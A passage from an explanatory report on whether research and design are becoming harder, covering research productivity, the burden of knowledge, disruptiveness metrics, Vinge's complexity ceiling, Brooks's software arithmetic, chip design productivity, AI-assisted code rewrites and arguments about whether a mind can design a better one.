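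The supply of easy problems may not be fixed, because a new instrument or field can create ones that did not exist before, as genetics did for rare diseases. The figures of Bloom and colleagues show a similar episode for the whole economy. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when growth recovered in the "new economy", but it still fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s. New fields appeared throughout that period, from semiconductors to gene editing, but they were not enough to keep research productivity level.

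Still, a long-run average can be a poor guide to a young field. The productivity of cancer research rose for about a decade before it fell, so someone measuring it in 1985 would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone measuring it in 2006.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) proposed a different explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. People are born knowing nothing about physics or chemistry, so they have to learn what others know before they can add to it. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones adds that "one must first climb up their backs". This learning takes longer as knowledge grows.

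Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower subject and relying on colleagues who know the rest. Benjamin Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

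To test the idea, Benjamin Jones used about 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found three trends:

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, an increase of 35 percent. It rose in every one of 36 technical categories.
- The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors became more specialised. The chance that someone working alone would switch to another field for their next patent fell by about 6 percent per decade.

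The age figure has the weakest support. Patents do not record dates of birth, so Benjamin Jones matched names and postcodes against a public website and found birthdays for about 55,000 inventors, or 7.5 percent of those in the United States. They were not a random sample, because patents listed postcodes only for inventors who had not yet signed over their rights, usually to an employer. In *Age and Great Invention* (2005), Jones also found a rise in age among much more famous people. Nobel Prize winners and great inventors were on average six years older when they made their achievements at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. They had started later and did not make up for it by being more productive at older ages.

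Each trend could have another cause, but the combination is harder to explain in other ways. Cheaper travel and communication might have produced larger teams, and universities might have lengthened their courses for unrelated reasons. But if inventors had studied for longer while the amount they needed to know stayed the same, their expertise should have become broader, and it became narrower.

Comparing fields gives a more mixed result. Benjamin Jones estimated how much earlier knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields with higher counts, teams were larger and lone inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, and patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. But the age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, regardless of the count. If the burden simply lengthened training,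 inventors in fields with higher counts should have started later.

Benjamin Jones's explanation is that people choose their field. They avoid fields that require extra years of study unless those fields also pay more, so the length of training evens out across fields, and people in the more demanding ones cope by specialising. Jones designed his model to account for these facts, so its fit with them does not confirm it.

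His formula for economic growth adds together the effects of the burden and fishing out, so growth figures alone cannot separate them. A measured β of 1 might come entirely from fishing out, or half of it might come from the time and specialisation people need to reach the frontier.

### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Other research examines how new work changes the direction of a field. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become steadily less "disruptive" since the mid-twentieth century. A disruptive paper makes earlier work obsolete, while a consolidating one builds on it. Many readers took the result as further evidence that science is slowing down.

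The measure, called the CD index, uses the later papers that cite either a given paper or the works in its reference list. For each paper,

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If twelve later papers cite only the new paper, four cite both and four cite only the references, the score is (12 − 4) / 20 = 0.4. A score near 1 means almost all of these later papers cite the new paper without citing its references.

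If a paper has no references, B and R are zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that a software bug had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from one of the original charts, although the analysis still included them. Such entries had become less common as databases improved. Without them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. Holst and colleagues also looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that the databases listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them.

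Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains when they leave out every paper without references. On the critics' own data, the average paper's disruptiveness fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. With the critics' statistical model, the fall was about as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research but material such as editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. The database that Park and colleagues had used contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of those 48.

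*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on the same day in August 2026. Both sides still claim support, but the criticism has become milder. In 2024, Holst and colleagues called the faulty entries "the hidden drivers" of the decline. The title of the published version says only that they "can partially drive" it (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026). A real decline therefore seems likely, though smaller than the original charts suggested.

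*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Some of the studies measure the wording of patents or the similarity of car models instead of using citations. Park, Leahey and Funk helped write the paper, so it is not an independent verdict. The list includes exceptions, such as a study that found AI research became more disruptive after 2014, though another study found a decline in nearly every category of AI patents.

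These results are weaker evidence about design difficulty than the figures for chips and crops, because a field can progress rapidly by building on existing work, as the chip industry did for decades. But one finding that Wu and colleagues list does bear on difficulty. The share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the yearly number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Scientists now publish far more papers, so each highly disruptive paper appears alongside many more others. Fishing out, the burden of knowledge, or a publishing system that rewards quantity could each explain this.

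### What an AI that had read everything would change

An AI system that could absorb a whole literature would remove most of the burden of knowledge. The burden exists because people can't transfer what they have learned directly to others, so every generation has to start again. A company can train an AI system once and copy it as often as its hardware allows, and each copy starts with everything the first one learned. Training would cost more as the literature grew, but that cost would be spread across all the copies. They would not need to specialise for lack of time to study. A system that knew what Hoff, Mazor and Faggin knew could have designed the microprocessor without a team.

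The same system would still be left with the harder improvements, because people have already made the easy ones. If the next doubling of chip density requires a more difficult manufacturing process, even a designer that has read every paper on the subject will need that process.

The difference could decide whether progress accelerates. In the earlier example with r = 0.7, ten doublings take thirty years. If half of β came from the burden of knowledge and AI removed it, r would rise to 1.4 and the ten doublings would take about six years. If the burden accounted for only a tenth of β, r would rise to about 0.78, and progress would still slow down. Estimates of β from the history of human research may therefore be too high for AI researchers, but it is not clear by how much, because nobody has measured the burden's share of β.

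Reading everything also has limits. Scannell notes that much of the published biomedical literature may be false or irrelevant, and an AI system that learned from it could repeat its mistakes. Reading also can't supply a good disease model for Alzheimer's if nobody has built one. Many copies trained the same way may also make the same mistakes. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, leading models from four companies make strongly correlated errors in chemistry and physics, apparently because they learned from much the same text. If so, a thousand automated researchers would duplicate more of each other's work than a thousand people with different training, which would lower λ.

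Broad knowledge might also lead to new ideas. Benjamin Jones assumes that inventors who know more subjects have more ideas, partly because they can combine facts and methods from different fields. Specialisation may have left many easy discoveries unmade because no one person knew both of the fields involved. An AI system could make those discoveries quickly, and progress might speed up until they ran out. Further combinations would then be harder to find because of fishing out.

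## How much complexity human designers can handle

Design can also get harder because products become too complicated. Engineers may still have good ideas and all the knowledge they need, but the parts of a large system can interact in so many ways that nobody can make the whole work. A complexity ceiling would be a level of complexity above which human designers always fail. In his 1993 essay, Vinge gave something of this kind as the reason progress might end, and in later talks he described how that could happen.

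### Vinge's account of failing software

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) gave an audience of programmers four scenarios for the future of computing. In one, "Legacy Software Forever", the exponential growth of hardware levels off. He suggested this might happen because hardware engineers run out of inventiveness, or because software engineers find that "they can't manage complexity above a certain limit".

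Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, followed the software problem through to the end of Moore's law. He called the resulting period the "Age of Failed Dreams". It comes about as follows:

1. Programmers start more ambitious projects to make use of faster hardware, and the projects fail "in more and more spectacular ways". Some go so badly that the customer can only walk away.
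2. Customers stop paying for hardware that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down their improvements.
3. Moore's law ends, although engineers may not have met any physical barrier.
4. Research on new materials stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers.
5. Human-level AI never arrives, and neither do technologies that depend on it.

This reverses the feedback loop in Good's intelligence explosion, where better computers help engineers design even better ones. Here, bad software weakens the market for better computers, and the lack of better computers slows the research that could have produced them.

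The argument's first step had some basis in fact. In the talk, Vinge cited enormous software projects that had already failed at the FBI, the IRS and air traffic control. The step from failed projects to falling demand for faster chips is weaker, because chipmakers can lose many disappointed customers and still do well if others find a use for the chips.

Vinge expected simple, highly regular hardware, such as data storage, to stagnate last. Neural networks run well on regular hardware because training one means repeating the same arithmetic on enormous tables of numbers. The program that directs the training can be short, since most of the complexity ends up in the trained network rather than in code that a person has to write and understand. Vinge had considered this possibility too, and listed programming as "an exercise in training/teaching" among the kinds of software he associated with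 an approaching singularity.

Demand for chips has therefore continued despite the failures of large software projects. But the companies that train neural networks still need engineers to design the chips and the software that links thousands of them together. A limit on how complex a system people can design by hand could slow those companies down.

### Two rules of thumb

In both of his 2005 talks, Vinge repeated his half-joking law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Vinge (2005) introduced it in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* with the thought that maybe "Murphy's Law trumps Moore's Law".

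Suppose software scores one point for every doubling of hardware power since some early machine. On a computer a million times as powerful as that machine, it scores about 20, and on one a trillion times as powerful, about 40. Doubling the software's effectiveness therefore means squaring the hardware's power. If hardware power doubles every two years, going from 20 to 40 takes 40 years, and going from 40 to 80 takes another 80 years.

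At a score of 20, a customer who buys a machine twice as powerful gets software that is only 5 percent more effective. Many customers would keep the old machine, which would explain the fall in demand in Vinge's scenario.

Under this law, progress would also slow in the case most favourable to an explosion, in which chips do all the research on chips. The next doubling would add 5 percent to design capacity but, on the figures of Bloom and colleagues, 14 percent to design difficulty.

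Chip engineers had a similar saying. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) set out what the industry would need to keep Moore's law going. A footnote in ITRS's *Design* (2001) mentions a "Law of Observed Functionality", by which a product's transistor count grows exponentially while its value to the user grows only linearly. The footnote credits an article T. Claasen published in July 1998, the year Vinge proposed his own version.

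However, value to consumers may be a poor guide to value in research. A phone's owner may barely notice a chip that is twice as fast, but a laboratory with twice the computing power can run twice as many experiments.

Vinge also quoted a law he credited to Steve Edelson. It holds that if knowledge grows exponentially, so does the number of inventions that people could make but don't. In 2007 Vinge extended the law to important insights in general and attributed the missed ones partly to "the failure of merely human minds to keep up".

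Possible inventions can multiply faster than people can examine them. If an invention combines two known facts, 1,000 facts give 499,500 possible pairs, and doubling the facts to 2,000 roughly quadruples the pairs to almost two million. If people have time to examine only 100,000 pairs, the number they miss rises from about 400,000 to 1.9 million.

Edelson's law is hard to reconcile with a strong form of fishing out, because the law implies that the stock of missed ideas keeps growing and that there are too few minds to find them. It is therefore more consistent with a delay until AI systems can search the untried combinations than with a permanent slowdown.

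### Why complexity defeats designers

The computer scientist Frederick Brooks had managed the development of a very large software system at IBM. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) distinguished between accidental and essential difficulties in software. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. Essential difficulties belong to the task itself. For example, a payroll program has to apply every tax rule correctly, whatever language the programmer uses.

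Complexity is one of the essential difficulties. According to Brooks, programs are unusually complex for their size because no two parts are alike. When programmers notice two similar parts, they merge them into one. An architect can make a building taller by repeating the same floor, but a larger program needs more distinct parts. These parts also interact, so complexity grows much faster than size. A program with only 30 on-off settings has more than a billion possible states, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years.

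Much of this complexity is also arbitrary, because programmers have to fit their work to rules and interfaces that different people designed at different times, often for no deep reason. Physicists, by contrast, can hope to find simple laws behind a messy phenomenon.

Brooks used the distinction to estimate the most that a new tool could achieve. If accidental work takes up half of a project, a tool that removes all of it only doubles productivity. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work makes up at least nine-tenths of the project. Brooks doubted that it did, since earlier inventions such as high-level programming languages had already removed so much of it, so he expected no single development to bring a tenfold gain within a decade. He applied this forecast to artificial intelligence too, which at the time often meant programs that followed rules of thumb supplied by human experts.

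Brooks was predicting slow progress, not a ceiling. He thought that a disciplined effort on many fronts could still produce the tenfold improvement.

A company can also respond to a more complex system by hiring more people, but they then have to coordinate their work. Brooks had worked out the arithmetic in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. If every member of a team of n people has to coordinate with every other member, the number of links between them is

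n(n − 1) / 2

A team of ten people has 45 links between pairs of members. A team of a hundred is ten times as large but has 4,950 links, 110 times as many.

Suppose each link takes 20 minutes of each person's 40-hour week. Each member of the ten-person team spends three hours a week on coordination, which leaves the team 370 hours for other work. In a team of a hundred, each member spends 33 hours coordinating, which leaves the team 700 hours. A team of 60 would have 1,220 hours left, so the last 40 people to join reduce the work that gets done. In Jones's equation, by contrast, more researchers always bring faster progress as long as λ is above zero.

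New staff need training as well. In one of Brooks's examples, three people fall behind on a four-month task and their manager adds two more. One of the original three spends a month training them, so three person-months go to unplanned training. The project is just as late as it would have been without the newcomers. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he warned that this law was an outrageous oversimplification.

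### The chip industry's design gap

The chip industry once expected complexity to overwhelm its designers. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) describes what the industry called a "design productivity crisis". William Spencer, who worked at SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, reported that chip complexity was growing by roughly 60 percent a year while each designer's output grew by only about 20 percent. At those rates, a company that needed 100 designers for one chip would have needed almost 1,800 for its successor ten years later.

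The size of the gap depends on what counts as growth in complexity. Citing SEMATECH's 1997 warning, Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, puts manufacturing gains at about 40 percent a year. At that rate, the 100 designers would have become about 470. Foster says the industry never felt the gap's effects.

It avoided them largely by making designers more productive. ITRS's *Design* (2011) measures a designer's output in gates, small circuits of about four transistors each. The table gives the estimated output after each major change.

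| Year | Change in how engineers design chips | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Software places and connects blocks of circuitry | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from description to layout | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | A single set of tools for the steps from description to layout | 91,000 |
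| 2003 | A single set of tools for checking designs | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Designers describe the chip at a more abstract level | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processors on one chip | 1,200,000 |

Output rose 300-fold, or about 31 percent a year instead of 20. Most of the increase came from avoiding new design work. An engineer designs and tests a block once, and other engineers then put it into many different chips. Reused blocks and identical processors together multiplied output by 37, and all the other changes multiplied it by about eight. One of those other changes was to have a single engineer do the whole job of designing a block. This raised output by 64 percent, perhaps because fewer people had to coordinate, which fits Brooks's arithmetic.

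The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) estimated that the hardware for a typical chip in a portable device cost $25.7 million to design in 2011. With the design methods of 1990, it would have cost about $7.7 billion. Nobody would have paid that, so without the newer methods companies would have had to sell much simpler chips. These figures are rough, and a Japanese working group put designers' output in 1999 at 6 to 12 times the estimate in the table.

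The industry also shifted some of the work from hardware designers to programmers. Filling a chip with memory and identical processors saves work for the hardware designer, but the chip does little until programmers write software for it. In 2011 the ITRS reported that demand for this software was doubling every ten months, while productivity in writing software closely tied to the hardware doubled only every five years. At those rates, demand grows 64-fold in the time it takes a programmer's output to double. Hardware was improving faster than people could write programs to use it, as Vinge had predicted, but chipmakers kept putting more transistors on their chips.

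Checking designs also became a growing burden. By 2001, according to the ITRS, microprocessor projects employed twice as many engineers to verify the design as to create it. In *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities* (2020), specialists in chip-design software still considered the productivity gap a key challenge and thought it was widening.

Foster and the workshop participants disagree less than it seems. Chipmakers kept delivering more complex chips but had to keep inventing new methods to do so, as one would expect if design was getting harder and design capacity was roughly keeping up. Nobody in the industry reported a level of complexity at which design stopped.

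### Hanson's replies and Simon's watchmakers

Robin Hanson had described this pattern in his 1998 discussion with Vinge. He pointed out that computers had in effect been making engineers much smarter for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because design tasks had become harder at the same time. The later roadmap figures fit this well, since designers became 300 times as productive in 21 years and the industry needed the increase to maintain its pace.

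Hanson offered the reply as an objection to the intelligence explosion, but it also counts against the halt Vinge described. If greater ability and greater difficulty roughly cancel out, progress continues at a roughly steady rate. Hanson gave other examples of improvement without acceleration. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of education eventually adds less to a student's productivity. Average scores on intelligence tests rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate.

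The history of chips is better evidence that progress will not halt than that it will not accelerate sharply. Computers helped design new chips, but people still did much of the work, and the number of designers did not double whenever chips improved. Steady progress under those conditions does not show that progress would stay steady once machines did all the work.

Hanson also argued that even if one person can handle only so much complexity, humanity as a whole has no such limit. Groups already understand things that none of their members understands alone, and manage systems too complex for any one person. He saw no reason why the limits of individuals should halt progress, even without superhuman machines.

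Brooks's formula seems to contradict this because it assumes that everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, which can take up all of a larger group's time. If a hundred people split into ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, there are 495 links (450 within the teams and 45 between the leaders) instead of 4,950. This works only if the product also divides into ten largely independent parts.

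The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon used a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) to explain why such a division matters. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch as a single unit, so the unfinished watch falls apart whenever a customer interrupts him. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

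Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Hora completes about nine out of ten groups on the first attempt, while Tempus completes only about four watches in every 100,000 attempts. On average, Tempus places 2.3 million parts for each finished watch, and Hora places about 1,200. The two are equally skilled, but Hora's design keeps an interruption in one group from destroying the rest of the watch.

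Simon concluded that complex systems in nature and engineering should often consist of nearly independent parts, with strong interactions inside each part and weak ones between them. The reuse of chip blocks depended on this near-independence, which let an engineer treat a processor from another company as a single component without understanding its hundreds of thousands of gates.

Dividing a system in this way can waste speed and power, because the blocks need standard connections and safety margins. Blocks may also become less independent as technology advances. When wires are thin and close together, a signal in one can disturb its neighbour. For reasons like this, ITRS called in 2001 for people from traditionally separate specialities to merge their work. In 2011 it described all the steps from specification to manufacture as "seriously interdependent".

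Hanson's reply therefore holds for systems that people can divide into nearly independent parts with acceptable drawbacks. To defend the idea that progress could halt, Vinge would need to identify a system that progress depends on and that nobody can divide this way. A machine with human-level intelligence might have been a candidate in 2005, when many researchers still hoped to write its software by hand. Engineers have since avoided much of the difficulty of writing such software by training neural networks instead.

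### Rewriting large programs in 2026

In the Age of Failed Dreams, programmers would live with old software that nobody could replace. Vinge joked that they might finally have time to go back over a century of bad programs and redo them "in a clean and rational way", but he doubted that they would.

In 2026 engineers began to replace large programs much faster, with AI systems doing most of the work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's AI model Claude.

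GitHub, which hosts software and helps people write it, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer did most of it with a team's support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line. The engineer also estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

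These projects show that a small number of people can now manage changes to very large programs. The projects also avoided much of the coordination that Brooks described. A team of 20 has 190 pairs of members who may need to coordinate, while a single engineer directing AI agents has few colleagues to consult.

The process handled nearly 49,000 lines of Bun's code a day, and a person reading 500 lines an hour would need almost 100 hours to read that much. Nobody could have checked the whole program at that rate in 11 days, so people have to rely largely on automatic tests to know whether it works. A designer can then change a system safely without understanding every part of it, but only if the tests are good enough to catch errors in code that no person has ever read.

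But rewriting a working program is much easier than designing a new one. Moving a program from one language to another is almost entirely what Brooks called accidental work, because the underlying design stays the same. His argument against tenfold gains doesn't apply where accidental work makes up more than nine-tenths of the job, so a very fast port is compatible with what he said about new software.

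The old program also shows what each part should do and how the parts fit together, which is most of what a designer normally has to work out. It makes testing easier too, because an engineer can give both versions the same input and compare the results. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks allotted a third of a new project's schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing. On those proportions, an AI system that wrote all the code instantly would shorten a new project by only a sixth. Today's systems also help with planning and testing, but in a new project they have no finished version to copy.

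The hardest new projects may not even have a clear goal. In 2005 Vinge used the term "Mongo Projects" for very large things that people badly want but can describe only vaguely, although they are sure they will recognise success when they see it. A port of Bun is close to the opposite, since the existing program defines success in detail. People had also already designed Bun, so translating it can't show that AI systems can exceed the limits of human designers.

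Rewriting code quickly could still make new design easier. Brooks recommended building quick prototypes to find out what customers need, and adding functions to software as people use it. Early mistakes often become too hard to correct once a large program depends on them. If engineers can rebuild half a million lines of code in under two weeks, they can try a design, learn what is wrong with it and start again. They can then do some of the work of finding a good design through repeated trials, which AI systems can make much faster.

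Chip design is a better test of new work, because a company has to produce a new design for each generation. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) collects some of the gains that sellers of design software have reported. Cadence claims up to a tenfold rise in productivity on some design and checking tasks, and says one cycle of checks fell from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys reports producing a checked circuit description up to 50 times faster in a demonstration. All these figures are for single tasks, not the design of a whole chip.

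In the scenarios in *Between Spark and Silicon*, the total time spent on a reusable block of circuitry falls by 21 to 67 percent, making the work at most three times as fast. Even that gain could disappear if designs become more complex or engineers have to check them more thoroughly before accepting them.

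## Whether a mind can design one better than itself

An intelligence explosion can begin only if people build a machine that designs machines better than they do. Some sceptics think human intelligence is too limited for this. If the same limit applied to every mind, a machine as intelligent as a human could not build one more intelligent than itself either, and Good's series of ever better machines would never start.

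### The argument from self-understanding

The most sweeping version of this objection tries to show that no mind could ever do it:

1. To design something, a designer must understand it completely.
2. To understand a mind completely, a designer must hold a full model of it in their own mind.
3. No mind can hold a full model of itself, because a part cannot contain the whole.
4. A better mind would be at least as complicated as the designer's, so the designer could not hold a model of that either.
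5. Therefore no mind can design one better than itself.

Step 3 is right about a mind that works alone and from memory. If a memory of a billion bits held an exact record of its own contents, it would have no room for anything else. But designers can write things down. Engineers keep the circuits of a modern processor in files and study one block at a time, so no one has to memorise them all. A complete description can also be far shorter than the thing it describes, as with a wall of a million identical bricks.

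Step 4 is doubtful too. A pocket calculator is far simpler than a brain and beats every human at arithmetic. General intelligence may need more machinery than arithmetic does, but nobody has shown that it needs as much as a human brain has.

The biggest weakness is step 1. Evolution produced human minds through random variation and natural selection, without understanding anything. Evolution isn't a mind, so this doesn't directly refute a claim about what minds can do, but people can copy the method by making many variants of a machine and keeping the ones that perform best. Evolution is poor evidence about how long that would take. It took almost four billion years to produce humans, but a designer with a goal and a good test should need far fewer trials.

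### Von Neumann's self-copying machines

John von Neumann's work on automata includes a mechanical version of the same argument, which Quotewise's *John von Neumann* reproduces. An automaton that makes another must contain a complete description of it and rules for building it. It therefore seems that the maker must be more complicated than the product, so complexity should be "degenerative" and fall with every generation. Von Neumann noted that living organisms suggest the opposite.

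Von Neumann outlined his theory in a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, and developed it in five lectures at the University of Illinois the next year. Arthur Burks later edited and completed his work as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). His solution was to separate the description of a machine from the machinery that uses it. As WordDisk's *Von Neumann universal constructor* explains, a general-purpose constructor reads a tape and builds whatever machine the tape describes, and a copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The new machine receives the copy.

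The constructor's size does not limit what it can build, because a longer tape can describe a larger machine. Suppose a machine of 10,000 parts carries a tape that describes itself, and its copier mistakenly repeats a stretch of tape that describes 50 parts. The child still has 10,000 parts, because the parent built it from the original tape, but it carries the longer copy. When the child reproduces, the grandchild has 10,050 parts. Complexity has risen without any machine in the line having to understand the change.

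Most such mistakes would ruin the machine, so lasting improvement also requires selection. This process becomes possible at von Neumann's threshold, below which automata can produce only simpler ones. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he considered self-copying alone trivial, since even crystals do it without growing more complex, and he wanted to find the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection could start. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, adds that he saw evolution as a way to produce complex automata that could solve real problems.

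Von Neumann's result disproves the general rule that a maker must be more complicated than its product. It does not show that a more complex machine will be more intelligent, or estimate how many generations a useful improvement would take.

### Training a mind instead of designing it

Today's leading AI systems rely on neural networks, which developers train instead of designing part by part. A network contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. For each training example, a program measures the error in the network's output and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

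A network with a single weight illustrates the procedure. It multiplies its input by the weight, which starts at 1. Given an input of 2, it should produce 6, but it produces 2, an error of 4. The training rule adds a fifth of the error to the weight, which brings it to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the error 2.4. Each correction removes 40 percent of the remaining error, and after ten corrections the weight is about 2.99. The right value is 3, but that number appears nowhere in the rule. With billions of weights, the programmer still understands the rule but can no longer say what each weight contributes to the result.

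Step 1 of the self-understanding argument therefore fails for machines as well as for evolution. The makers have to understand the training procedure, which is far simpler than the system it produces. They also have to tell whether one version is better than another, because training improves only what the score measures.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. People needed some understanding to invent the present training methods, and they may need a deeper one to find better methods. If the present methods stopped producing gains, progress could be delayed until somebody worked out a theory of intelligence, which nobody yet has, or found a method that did not need one.

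### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011 that such a theory would take a very long time to develop. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity in about 2045. They argued that a singularity was not near, but did not claim that it was impossible.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarises Allen and Greaves's argument that a machine with human-level intelligence needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software. Scientists could understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Their central premise, which *Existential risk from AI* quotes, was that nobody could write the software without a deep scientific understanding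 of cognition.

They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. *The Complexity Brake*, a blog post, reproduces a passage in which Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with a computer, whose memory consists of billions of identical transistors. Evolution and experience have refined every circuit in the brain separately, so a scientist who understands one circuit still has to study the next.

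Progress slows partly because of the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that researchers must learn before they can contribute. An AI system that had read the whole literature would largely escape this. The rest of the slowdown comes from the subject itself, because a theory with thousands of special cases is hard to extend even for someone who knows them all. But scientists sometimes find a simpler theory that replaces many special cases. One reader of the blog post gave Newton as an example, and another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there.

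Kurzweil answered the following week, in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011). His main objection, extracted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), is that the brain's circuits cannot all be unique. A separate design for each would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the inherited design has to fit in the genome, which Kurzweil put at only tens of millions of bytes after removing repetition. He had earlier estimated about 50 million, according to *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). Fifty million bytes spread over the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections is one bit for every 250,000 connections. Kurzweil concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns on an enormous scale.

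This is a good reply to the claim that every circuit has its own inherited design, but a weaker one to the brake, because a short description can still be very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries without working out perfect play. Kurzweil agreed with a critic, the biologist PZ Myers, that nobody could work out how the brain functions by reading the genome, and scientists would have to examine the brain. He also accepted that learning adds a great deal of information to the brain, but pointed out that it does the same for AI systems.

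Kurzweil also defended his forecast of accelerating progress by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics. He argued that individual projects are unpredictable but the overall trend in computing is steady, just as the path of one gas molecule is unpredictable but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. The comparison is weak because research became harder in most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues measured, whereas gas molecules do not become harder to move as the gas expands. He was more convincing when he said that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions.

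Events since 2011 support that last point. The leading AI systems of 2026 did not come from a detailed understanding of the brain, so the premise that such an understanding had to come first was wrong for a very wide range of intellectual work. Allen and Greaves may still have been right about neuroscience. As Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports, they wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how everything works together. But engineers built aircraft without having to simulate a bird, which suggests why the difficulty of understanding the brain mattered less than Allen and Greaves expected.

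The analogy does count against the idea of copying brains without understanding them. Cannon argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. A simulation could work without a theory of the whole brain, but its makers would still need to know how each kind of part behaves. And an exact copy of a human mind would be no more intelligent than the original.

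### Minds that have not improved themselves

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Max More doubted the leap from human-level machines to smarter ones. He argued that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to make people smarter, and he saw no reason why AI systems of the same ability should do better. An AI system might think much faster than a person, but a community of people can achieve the same effect by dividing up the work.

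The comparison leaves out how hard it is to experiment on people. Nobody can open a human brain, change how it learns and restore the earlier version if the change does harm. A scientist who altered human development would have to wait about twenty years to see the result in an adult, which allows five rounds of trial and error in a century. If a developer can test a change to an AI system in a month, a century allows 1,200 rounds. Developers can also copy a successful system immediately and run several versions side by side.

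Humans have made machines smarter, and their rapid progress in AI research is more relevant to what human-level AI systems could do than their failure to raise their own intelligence.

More was right that human-level AI would not automatically lead to superhuman AI. A thousand AI systems that match human researchers amount to a thousand more researchers, and whether they speed up progress depends on how quickly the work gets harder. He thought that without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, large gains might take years, decades or even centuries. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", which in this report's terms means fast but gradual improvement that never becomes runaway.

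Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the discussion, made a similar point about hardware. He imagined that researchers could already model a small insect's intelligence, and that in 40 years they would have a million times as much memory and processing speed. Both would grow by about that much if they doubled every two years. Without better design methods, he wrote, the result would be "a lot of very fast insects".

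Chislenko thought that better methods would have to come either from slow human designers or from automatic evolution, in which a program generates many designs and keeps the best. He expected much from automatic evolution, but thought that trials would take too long for some designs, such as spacecraft control systems, and that a failed trial would be too dangerous for others, such as software for nuclear power plants.

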